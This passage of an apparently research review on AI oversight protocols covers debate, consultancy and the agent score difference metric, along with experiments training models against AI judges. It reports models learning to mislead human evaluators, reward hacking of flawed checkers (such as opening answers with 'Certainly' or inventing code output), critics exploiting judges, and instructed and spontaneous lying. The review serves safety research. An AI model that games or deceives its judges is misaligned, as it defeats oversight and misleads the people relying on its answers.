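Their argument starts from the purpose of a training protocol, which is to make honesty the model's best policy. Training makes a behaviour more common if it earns more reward, and these protocols reward the model according to how far the judge ends up agreeing with it. Training therefore pushes the model towards the truth only if arguing for the true answer wins more agreement than arguing for a false one. Researchers should measure the size of that difference. Judge accuracy also depends on how often the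 model argues for the truth, which training may change.

### The agent score difference

To measure the difference, researchers run a protocol twice on a question with a known answer. In one run they tell the strong model to argue for the right answer, and in the other for a wrong one. Let p_T be the probability the judge gives the right answer when the model argues for it, and p_F the probability the judge gives the wrong answer when the model argues for that. The agent score difference (ASD) is

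ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. Under OpenTrust, where the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is 0.

In a simultaneous debate between two copies of the same model, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy researchers count as the one being scored. The probabilities then do add up to 1, and

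ASD = log (p_T / (1 − p_T)),

which is positive exactly when the judge leans towards the right answer. For this kind of debate, the ASD and the judge's accuracy measure essentially the same thing.

In consultancy, the two differ. The table compares a debate that leaves the judge 60% sure of the right answer with two kinds of adviser, one given a random side and one that chooses its own side and is right 90% of the time. It uses the same 0.8 and 0.6 for both advisers.

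| Protocol | Average probability given to the right answer | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 60% | 0.41 |
| Consultancy, side assigned at random | 60% | 0.29 |
| Consultancy, adviser right 90% of the time | 76% | 0.29 |

The second adviser makes the judge look much better informed, but the reward for telling the truth is the same as with the first. Researchers who use the ASD do not have to guess which side a future model would choose.

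### Baselines that stand for ways of training

The ASD also lets the unaided judge be evaluated as a training method, in which the judge states a probability without hearing from the model and the model earns reward for agreeing. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce the judge's labels. Comparing a protocol with this baseline therefore compares two training methods that a developer could choose, even if the judge has not read the text that the debaters have. If the judge knows nothing about the text, the baseline's ASD will be close to zero, so it will still be easy to beat.

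A second baseline, called propaganda, represents training on human feedback. The judge reads one argument for one answer, with no opponent and no chance to ask questions. The model's reward is the probability the judge then gives that answer. This simplifies actual practice, in which raters often compare two outputs and see a case for each answer if the outputs support different ones.

### One hundred arithmetic questions

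Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 word problems from GSM8K. For each problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong solution with a conceptual mistake rather than an arithmetic one. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku each argued with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 argued only without one, making five set-ups.

A logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is zero, so the researchers used a version of the ASD based on squared errors. Their formula simplifies to

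ASD = 2(p_T − p_F),

with a maximum of 2. The last column of the table divides the reported scores by two to recover the gap between the probabilities.

| Protocol | ASD | p_T − p_F, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 62 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |

Debate gave true answers the largest advantage over false ones. Two turns worked about as well as four, and simultaneous speeches worked about as well as alternating ones, but the researchers note that such simple problems may not need a long debate. A single unchallenged argument did no better than the judge's own opinion, and consultancy did far worse than having no adviser.

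The researchers conclude that talking to the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate, because consultancy differs from propaganda mainly in letting the judge ask questions. But they also gave the models different instructions. They told consultants that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. In the propaganda condition, they used the debaters' prompt and so told the models that an opponent would argue for the other answer. That prompt may have made the models argue more carefully, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from the conversation.

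The squared-error version is also closer to the old measure than you would expect from the argument for the ASD. If researchers assign sides at random, the judge's average probability for the right answer is 0.5 + ASD/4. That is 84% to 86% for debate, 81% for the unaided judge and 57% to 59% for consultancy, so scoring the judge by this average would have produced the same ranking as the ASD.

The new measure therefore does not explain why debate beat the unaided judge in this experiment but did not do so consistently in the same three researchers' 2024 experiment (Panickssery and colleagues). This experiment used newer debaters, some with calculators, and only one judge model. Debate's lead of about 3 to 5 points in average probability is also small for 100 questions.

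The logarithmic and squared-error versions of ASD can rank the same pairs of probabilities differently. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 give a higher ASD than 0.8 and 0.6 with logarithms (0.41 against 0.29), but a lower one with squared errors (0.2 against 0.4). A developer should use the version that matches the reward in the planned training.

### Whether the advantage grows with the model

To predict what would happen with stronger models, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues define an expected agent score (EAS), the reward a model can expect under a protocol:

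EAS = q_T log p_T + q_F log p_F.

Here q_T and q_F are the chances that the model argues for the right and the wrong answer. The researchers assume that the model favours the side that pays better:

q_T = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)).

When β is close to zero, the model almost always picks the side with the higher reward, and when β is very large, it picks at random. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, q_T is 57% if β is 1 and 95% if β is 0.1.

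They use the EAS to measure capability and check whether the ASD rises with it. The ASD rose in debate and propaganda but showed no clear trend in consultancy. They take the debate result as replicating Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate.

But part of this trend follows from the definitions. With β at 1, as in the experiment, q_T in a debate between identical models equals p_T, so the EAS is

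p_T log p_T + (1 − p_T) log (1 − p_T).

When p_T is above one half, this rises with p_T, and so does the ASD. The squared-error version behaves the same way. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness separately, so their result is stronger evidence than a trend across five set-ups.

The same weights give an expected judge score. A perfect judge scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores −0.5. Debate scored about −0.15 and the unaided judge −0.24. Consultancy scored between −0.55 and −0.63, which is worse than always answering 50%.

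### Models told to argue for a falsehood

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models being able to simulate dishonesty reasonably well. *Confirmation bias* warns that a model may argue badly for a wrong answer it has been told to defend, particularly after training that rewards truthful answers. Weak arguments for wrong answers lower p_F, which makes any protocol look better than it is.

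A model may also believe the false answer it defends. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 on which each model gave a consistent view. The models then debated both sides before a weaker judge model. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given earlier. On factual questions, some of the ASD may therefore come from models arguing less persuasively for answers they don't believe. A model that believed a false answer would not have this disadvantage when defending it.

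However, the models did not seem to be holding back. Another model compared their individual arguments and rated the arguments they made against their own views as clearer and more relevant. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show how this would affect a judge's accuracy.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares instructed lies with uninstructed ones. Eighteen models acted as customer-service agents in cases where a written policy settled what the customer was owed. The researchers counted a response as a lie only if the model had first shown, when asked neutrally, that it knew what the customer was owed. Models lied in about a quarter of cases when they had only a business incentive to deny the claim, and in about 69% when told to deny it and invent a reason.

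Among the 11 models that lied often enough under the incentive alone, a wary simulated customer caught 72% of the lies told under the incentive and 95% of the instructed ones. If judges also catch instructed lies more easily, an ASD based on instructed lies is too high. The comparison is confounded because the instructions to lie came with a deceptive role and worked examples. GPT-5.5 never lied in either condition, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. Models like these might still agree to argue for a wrong answer in an openly declared exercise, but how they argue may be little evidence of what they would do if they were deceptive.

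The two kinds of deception also look only partly alike inside a model. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. Classifiers trained on instructed deception distinguished spontaneous deception from honest answers with 89% balanced accuracy, close to the 93% for those trained on spontaneous deception. But when they also had to identify the type of deception, the classifiers trained on instructed deception recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. The study tested only one model, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) similarly found that a detection method that worked on intended deception failed on misleading answers a model had learned to give through human feedback.

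Elasky and colleagues avoid simulated dishonesty by having models write their own solutions and scoring the judge on the mistakes that occur naturally. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, p_T is the share of right answers it approves, p_F is the share of wrong answers it approves, and p_T − p_F is Youden's J.

However, their right and wrong solutions mostly come from different problems. A judge that approved every solution to an easy problem and rejected every solution to a hard one could have a high J, but it would reward right and wrong attempts at the same problem equally. Its ASD would be zero, because the ASD compares a true and a false answer to the same question. A better test would use a model's own right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

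### The arguments that training would find

Even a perfect imitation of a dishonest model would give only one sample of what such a model might say, whereas training tries many arguments and reinforces those that get the highest reward. Suppose the usual false argument convinces the judge with probability 0.6, but one in a hundred false arguments convinces it with probability 0.95. If the best true argument convinces the judge with probability 0.8, the ASD measured with the usual false argument is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29. Once training has found the best false argument, the ASD falls to log 0.8 − log 0.95 = −0.17, which means the false answer gets more reward than the true one.

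*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a test that uses training to do this search. The researchers trained a small model to give clues in a simplified version of the word game Codenames, where a clue should point a guesser to good words and away from bad ones. They simulated an overseer that ignored half of the bad words. In some runs, they also rewarded the model for clues that this overseer rated higher than a flawless overseer would have.

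With the extra reward, the model's true score fell from 2.78 to 1.73, while the score the overseer gave it fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. When a second model pointed out bad words that the overseer might have missed, the true score barely changed (2.95 without the extra reward and 2.87 with it). The task is artificial, and the second model was designed specifically to compensate for this flaw. But the method can expose a weakness that nobody thought to include in a prompt. Like the ASD, it requires a task where researchers can recognise the truth.

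### What a positive score establishes

A positive ASD shows that, on average, a particular judge rewarded the true arguments in the test more than the false ones. If a model in training produces similar true and false arguments, the first updates should make the true ones more common. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivized" in this limited sense, to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour locally more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

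They also show why a positive difference may not be enough. In their model, an auditor checks an answer with probability a, good behaviour earns r_A, and bad behaviour earns r_M if the auditor catches it. Bad behaviour also brings a separate gain Ω, for example because another part of training rewards confident answers. Training favours good behaviour only if

a(r_A − r_M) > Ω.

Suppose an AI's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer, which is 0.8 for a true answer and 0.6 for a false one. If the judge examines only half of the answers, telling the truth gives the AI an average advantage of 0.1. A separate gain of 0.15 from misleading people would outweigh that advantage, even though the ASD is positive.

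Rewarding true answers also differs slightly from rewarding honesty, which means saying what one believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a reward based only on behaviour cannot directly target a model's beliefs, though it can do so indirectly if the checking is perfect. For example, a referee who gets a bonus for every decision that an infallible video review confirms earns the most by calling what he thinks happened. If the review made predictable mistakes, he would earn more by copying them.

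An average ASD can hide such mistakes. For example, the probabilities might be 0.9 for the truth and 0.5 for a falsehood on 90 questions, but 0.4 and 0.8 on another 10. The average ASD is 0.46, which looks good, but a model that can recognise the 10 questions earns most by telling the truth on the other 90 and misleading the judge on those 10. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest that future work should look at the worst scores as well as the average, since a single harmful answer could cause a disaster.

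In the test, researchers also tell the model which answer to defend, including the right one, whereas in training the model has to find the right answer itself. Elasky and colleagues note that a safety case for debate needs assumptions about exploration and convergence as well as an accurate signal. If the model never produces the right answer to a hard question, the judge has no true argument to reward, however high the ASD is on that question.

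## What happens to the model trained on the signal

A developer can use a positive score difference to predict which way a judge's verdicts will first push a model. The model's final behavior depends on what it learns over hundreds of updates, so the most direct test is to train it and check the result. By this criterion, a protocol succeeds if the model's own first answers become more accurate than they would have without the protocol and the improvement lasts as training continues.

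The criterion is the proposer's accuracy, not the quality of the debate. In a post about their 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues say they would deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic and any later turns. In their view, the critic may even lie, as long as the first answers end up correct and aligned.

### The floor, the ceiling and the starting point

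To set the floor, researchers train the proposer on the judge's verdict without a critic. The proposer writes a solution, the judge approves or rejects it, and the verdict is the reward. To set the ceiling, they train the same model with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards it whenever its final answer matches the answer key.

A judge working alone can still give useful rewards, so the floor set by judge-only training is often higher than the model's starting accuracy. Suppose a model starts at 60% and reaches 70% with judge-only training, 74% with debate and 80% with the answer key, which sets the ceiling. Debate training raises accuracy by 14 points, but judge-only training would have raised it by 10. Debate therefore contributes 4 points, or 40% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

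The floor also changes during training. If the judge-only model has dropped to 55% after twice as much training, while the other two have stayed where they were, debate now recovers 19 of 25 points, or 76%. The percentage of the gap recovered therefore means little unless researchers also report when in training they measured it.

Judge-only training can make a model worse. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained one model for 150 steps against an exact checker and against deliberately faulty ones. The exact checker raised the model's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. With one checker that was too lenient, the true score fell to 0.667, while the checker's own score was 0.940. A protocol that beat this baseline by five points would still have produced a worse model than no training, so the untrained model belongs in the comparison too.

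### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* provides early evidence that people's approval can rise in this way. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. They based the rewards on automatic imitations of human judgement. For the question-answering model, they tried a model of what people generally prefer in chatbots and a model of how people had rated arguments on this task. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

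People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely changed.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
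| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, ratings from this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the second row, readers did worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

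As a check, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flawed rewards, not the training method, therefore seem to have caused the problem. The study had no critic, so it shows how badly training can go without one, but not whether an oversight protocol would do better.

### A judge who rejects more and more right answers

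Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which another team added a critic. That team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder problems in the MATH dataset. The model both proposed and criticised solutions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, judged whether each solution was valid. In a longer version, the proposer could reply to the critic, and the critic then had the last word. The critic was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution.

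With this judge, both forms of debate raised accuracy on held-out problems to a level between those of judge-only training and RLVR. But the judge became much less reliable. In the longer version, its agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to argue forcefully against every solution, even correct ones.

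The team also tried Qwen itself as the judge. The training curves were then too close together to distinguish the protocols. At the start of training, this judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. Training on its verdict alone worked nearly as well as training on the answer key, so debate had little room to improve the results.

A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse. We can illustrate this with 1,000 hypothetical solutions, 700 of them correct, by comparing a judge early in training with the same judge after the critic has learned to attack every solution.

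| Measure | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions approved | 40% | 5% |
| Judge's accuracy | 81% | 49.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The later judge is wrong half the time and would be more accurate if it approved everything. But it is still six times as likely to approve a right solution as a wrong one. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A harsher judge lowers that average, and right attempts still tend to score above it.

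These results come from a single random seed. The team also worked harder on the debate prompts than on the judge-only prompts, and it told the debaters to seek the truth without testing how much that instruction mattered. Some of debate's lead could therefore come from better prompts. Another problem, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that Qwen had nearly mastered the dataset before training. They think this led the team to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

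### Picking the best of many answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment proposed a cheaper way to predict their results. For each question, its researchers collected 50 solutions, had a judge score them, and calculated what would happen if they drew n at random and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n selection. Increasing n selects more strongly for high judge scores, as longer training does, but without updating a model.

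If the solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), the chance of ending up with the solution ranked r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. Proposer accuracy is the probability that the selected solution is right. If it falls as n grows, stronger selection for the judge's approval is producing more wrong answers.

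The researchers added a critic by collecting 50 critiques of every solution and averaging the judge's scores after it read them. For a stronger critic, they gave more weight to the critiques that lowered the judge's score the most. A rebuttal round added 20 replies to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. The main experiment had only 28 questions, which covered programming, the ARC-AGI grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and arguments in the main runs, without hidden reasoning, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B.

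Without a critic, selecting solutions for the weak judge's approval lowered accuracy on programming but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic generally helped. Adding a rebuttal as well helped further on programming and puzzles, but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs.

To check whether the gains came merely from the extra text, Arcadia Alignment ran a control in which the proposer worked alone but could think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but on Lean proofs, giving the extra tokens to the proposer worked better than giving them to a critic.

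The control matches the length of one debate, but each solution's score in the debate condition came from a pool of critiques. In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, averaging over many critiques had a large effect. A stricter control would let the proposer or the judge use as many tokens as all those critiques combined. On the programming questions, the researchers did let the judge reason and give eight verdicts. This improved accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little, which suggests that the critiques contributed something the judge could not easily work out alone.

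Best-of-n selection also cannot show whether an improvement lasts. It chooses among answers the model already gives, one question at a time, whereas a model in training can discover a trick on one question and use it on all the others. Arcadia Alignment regards success in this test as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

### Google DeepMind's training runs

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the AIME competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

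As in the Qwen experiment, one model played both proposer and critic. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the proposer's reward was the share that approved it. If six verdicts approved, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both could reason privately at length, but the critic's visible argument was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FN be the numbers of right solutions that the judge approves and rejects, and TN and FP the numbers of wrong solutions that it rejects and approves. Then

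MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. In the invented example above, it falls from 0.53 to 0.27. Its sign matches that of Youden's J, so a positive value means the judge approves a larger share of right solutions than of wrong ones.

In judge-only training, the reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, MCC held up for much longer. Accuracy climbed more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and stayed near its peak.

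| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only (floor) | 72.63% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.74% | 4 |
| Answer key (ceiling) | 77.30% | 1 |

Debate's peak is 2.11 points above the floor, and the ceiling is 4.67 points above it. The performance gap recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%.

This figure is fragile because its denominator is so small. The ceiling comes from one run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 75.85%. If that were the true ceiling, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. The choice of floor matters just as much. Weak-to-strong studies start from the supervisor's own accuracy, which here is 66.7%. From that floor, debate recovered 76% of the gap, but judge-only training already recovered 56%.

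Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used the same validation answers to find each run's peak and to measure it. A run that stays near its best for longer has more chances of a lucky high reading, which could slightly favour debate. Debate probably has a modest advantage at the peak, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

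### Why staying at the peak may matter more

The researchers consider the two-point gain less important than the fact that it lasted. They could find the judge-only peak because they had an answer key. On a task without one, a developer would see only a rising reward and have no obvious reason to stop. Suppose judge-only accuracy peaks at 73% and later falls to 65%, while debate reaches 75% and stays there. If the developer stops both runs late, leaving out the critic lowers accuracy by 10 points, compared with 2 points at the peaks.

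Testing the model on new problems would not help if the judge also marked those. In the judge-only runs, the reward rose on both training and validation problems, and the gap between the two was much smaller than under RLVR. Apparently, what the model learned about persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than what it learned about mathematics.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit. They consider a checker that approves every right answer and possibly some wrong ones. The checker gives the same rewards, and training produces the same record, whether or not some of the approved answers are wrong. A monitor that has access only to this record can't tell the two cases apart, however long the record is. The solution is to have someone check a sample of the approved answers against the truth.

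For tasks where experts can check only a few answers, at great expense, a small sample might be enough to detect a collapse in accuracy. If a model is right 75% of the time, 300 checked answers give its accuracy to within about 5 points either way. Getting within 1 point would take about 7,200. With 300, a developer could detect a 10-point fall in accuracy but could not locate a peak two points high.

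Other warning signs may be easier to obtain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with rewards from an AI judge that scored answers against a list of written criteria. With a weak judge, the model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while the training reward was still rising.

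Their warning sign comes from the model itself. They put the criteria in the prompt, have the model write responses, and calculate how probable those same responses would be without the criteria:

Δ = average log-probability without the criteria − average log-probability with them.

Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the point where a panel of three stronger models rated the responses highest. If this pattern held more widely, developers could use the peak to stop judge-only training near its best point, and debate's ability to keep working for longer would matter less. The pattern is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues, which rules out a guarantee but allows the pattern to hold on some tasks.

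The panel is not ground truth either, and stronger AI judges can be wrong in the same direction as weak ones. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger "gold-standard" judge, then trained other models on the small judges' verdicts. Some of those models also earned excellent scores from the larger judge, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the models had learned to deceive it. One of these models also did very well on a public benchmark with a different AI judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the truth when testing debate on tasks without answer keys. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that people would need to read some of the answers too.

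### What the stability depended on

Debate was unstable by default. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think a critic that exploits the judge is probably the normal outcome of this kind of training unless developers restrict it.

A critic limited to 150 words may not be able to explain a subtle error. The limit also brings back part of the problem of choosing a stopping point. The researchers used an answer key to check that a given limit worked, but a developer on another task would have to choose a limit without an answer key. The developer could see from the rewards that a critic was winning almost every time, but would find it harder to notice a limit that was slightly too loose or that shut out good criticism.

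Slower training may also explain some of the stability. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. At any given step, the debate model had therefore changed less than the judge-only model, with less opportunity to learn bad behavior. A longer judge-only run at the lower rate would show how much this matters. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because it would not obviously lead to a higher peak on its own. When the researchers paired proposers and critics from different points in training, neither role seemed to improve consistently in the later stages, which fits a real plateau better than a delayed decline.

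The protocol's design mattered more when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Judge-only training then went wrong sooner, ordinary debate held up better, and debate with a rebuttal did best. Its final accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In earlier tests, adding a rebuttal had not helped the stronger judge, presumably because ordinary debate already kept it reliable.

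To give the judge-only method a fair chance, they also tried two changes that might have made judging easier. One showed the judge two solutions to compare, and the other had the proposer set out its work in short numbered steps. Both did worse than the plain version. In another test, they told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, but this also happened in most of the judge-only runs. The result is therefore evidence that rewards can override a prompt, but only weak evidence about debate in particular.

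All of these results come from mathematics, where a single final answer is right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasion from good reasoning on subjective questions. But their set-up may have made the judge's task unnaturally difficult, because the judge had to rule on the final answer and not the reasoning. A judge that found a flaw in the reasoning might still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer was right.

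### Does a failing judge matter if the proposer improves?

If proposer accuracy is the only measure, the Qwen experiment succeeded with its weak judge. But it also counts as reward hacking under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which is a falling MCC. Arcadia Alignment favors measuring success by proposer accuracy, arguing that the judge's accuracy doesn't have to rise as long as its verdicts remain informative on average. The Qwen team accepted that someone who cares only about the proposals might tolerate a less accurate judge, but thought the judge's decline might be its most important finding.

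The effect on training depends on which kind of error the judge makes. In the judge-only runs, judges increasingly approved wrong answers, which reinforces mistakes. The Qwen critic mostly made the judge reject right answers, which only withholds a reward. A proposer facing such a critic has to write solutions that are hard to attack, and Kenton and colleagues see some sense in such a demanding test.

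However, the difference between the approval rates for right and wrong answers can shrink to zero. If the judge in the invented example went on to approve 2% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, the rewards would contain no information about correctness, and MCC would be zero. The collapse without word limits suggests this is a practical risk. A falling MCC can therefore be an early warning even while accuracy is still rising, so it makes sense to report both and use proposer accuracy to decide whether the run succeeded.

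How the critic wins also matters because, in Kenton and colleagues' runs, the same weights play both proposer and critic, so the model a developer deploys has also practised misleading a judge. They leave the effect of debate training on deception as a question for future work. Proposer accuracy on mathematics problems would not measure this effect.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

The original case for debate depends on both models improving: as the proposer finds better ways to mislead, the critic should find better ways to expose it. Arnesen and colleagues had earlier found that judges became more accurate when models were trained against an opponent. Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary runs, using a critic that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. They conclude that training the proposer and critic together is essential.

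Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference to the overall results. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming questions because they more often found an input on which the program failed. On another question, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and selecting for damage made the results worse. The researchers call the overall result inconclusive because their method could have missed a small benefit.

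The two findings may be compatible. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, the proposer never learned anything about the critic. A proposer in training faces the same critic thousands of times and can learn which errors the critic misses, so a fixed critic might help at first and become useless later. Selecting from 10 or 20 answers probably optimizes too weakly against the critic to reach that point. But Kenton and colleagues give few details of their runs with fixed critics, and those critics may just have been poor.

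Training a critic also doesn't guarantee that it will be useful. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic in two ways, against a fixed proposer. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could recognise mistakes, so the obstacle was apparently the judge, which may have been too inconsistent or too resistant to persuasion.

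*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports worse results with a more elaborate protocol. One model broke a claim about a story into smaller claims, and a second estimated how likely each was to be true. A stronger model then checked the simplest claims, and both debaters trained on the results. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information, and did not become more truthful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the strategies that are best in theory and those that training can find. Their debaters had only about a billion parameters and had to reason about passages several thousand words long, so the task may have been too hard for them.

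A critic is easier to train when something more reliable than the judge settles disputes. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a requirement that a piece of work probably fails to meet, and an external validator checks whether it does fail. The critic and the model that produced the work both learn from the result, and the critic gains nothing from an objection that the validator rejects. This removes the main bad incentive that the Google DeepMind and Qwen critics had, but it assumes a trustworthy check on each point, which a weak judge may be unable to provide. Debate before a weak judge still needs an experiment that trains the same proposer against a fixed critic and a learning one, with equal compute, until one of them fails.

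## How reliable a protocol has to be

A protocol can beat every baseline and still make too many mistakes for the job. Suppose a judge working alone is right about 98% of a model's answers, and debate raises this to 99%. Debate has halved the errors, but over a million training episodes the judge still gives 10,000 wrong verdicts. Comparing debate with a baseline doesn't show whether that is acceptable, because that depends on how training on those verdicts changes the model and how much harm a wrong answer can do.

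Other industries set absolute limits on failure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) cites American limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 answers, someone would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen answers and find no failures. Most debate experiments have used between a few dozen and about a thousand questions.

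### Errors that training can find

If the 10,000 wrong verdicts are random, they do little harm. Suppose the judge approves 1% of wrong answers and rejects 1% of right ones, whatever the answers contain. Youden's J is then 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by only 2%. Training can survive much higher error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. In one study, which reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, the model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. A different model, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

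Suppose all 10,000 errors come from one kind of wrong answer that the judge always approves, and that 1% of the model's answers are of this kind when training starts. Each one earns the full reward, so training makes them more common. If they grow to half of all answers, the judge will make 500,000 errors in the next million episodes, even though it hasn't changed.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained small models on decimal arithmetic, using a correct checker with an added flaw. In one version, the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start with that word, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write what looked like Python code and make up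 the code's output.

The checker's error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low merely stalled training. One that accepted near misses in only one direction made fewer errors but caused accuracy to collapse.

A model learns a flaw only if it encounters it often enough, so some systematic errors do little damage. Gupta and Joshi report that a model did not learn a trigger word that worked only half the time, and that leaky programming tests inflated one model's reward without changing its real accuracy. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

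The survey also includes an experiment in which training a model with judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On that task, a protocol that raised the judge's accuracy from 70% to 80% would beat the unaided judge by 10 percentage points, but training with it would still make the model worse. The threshold will be different for other tasks.

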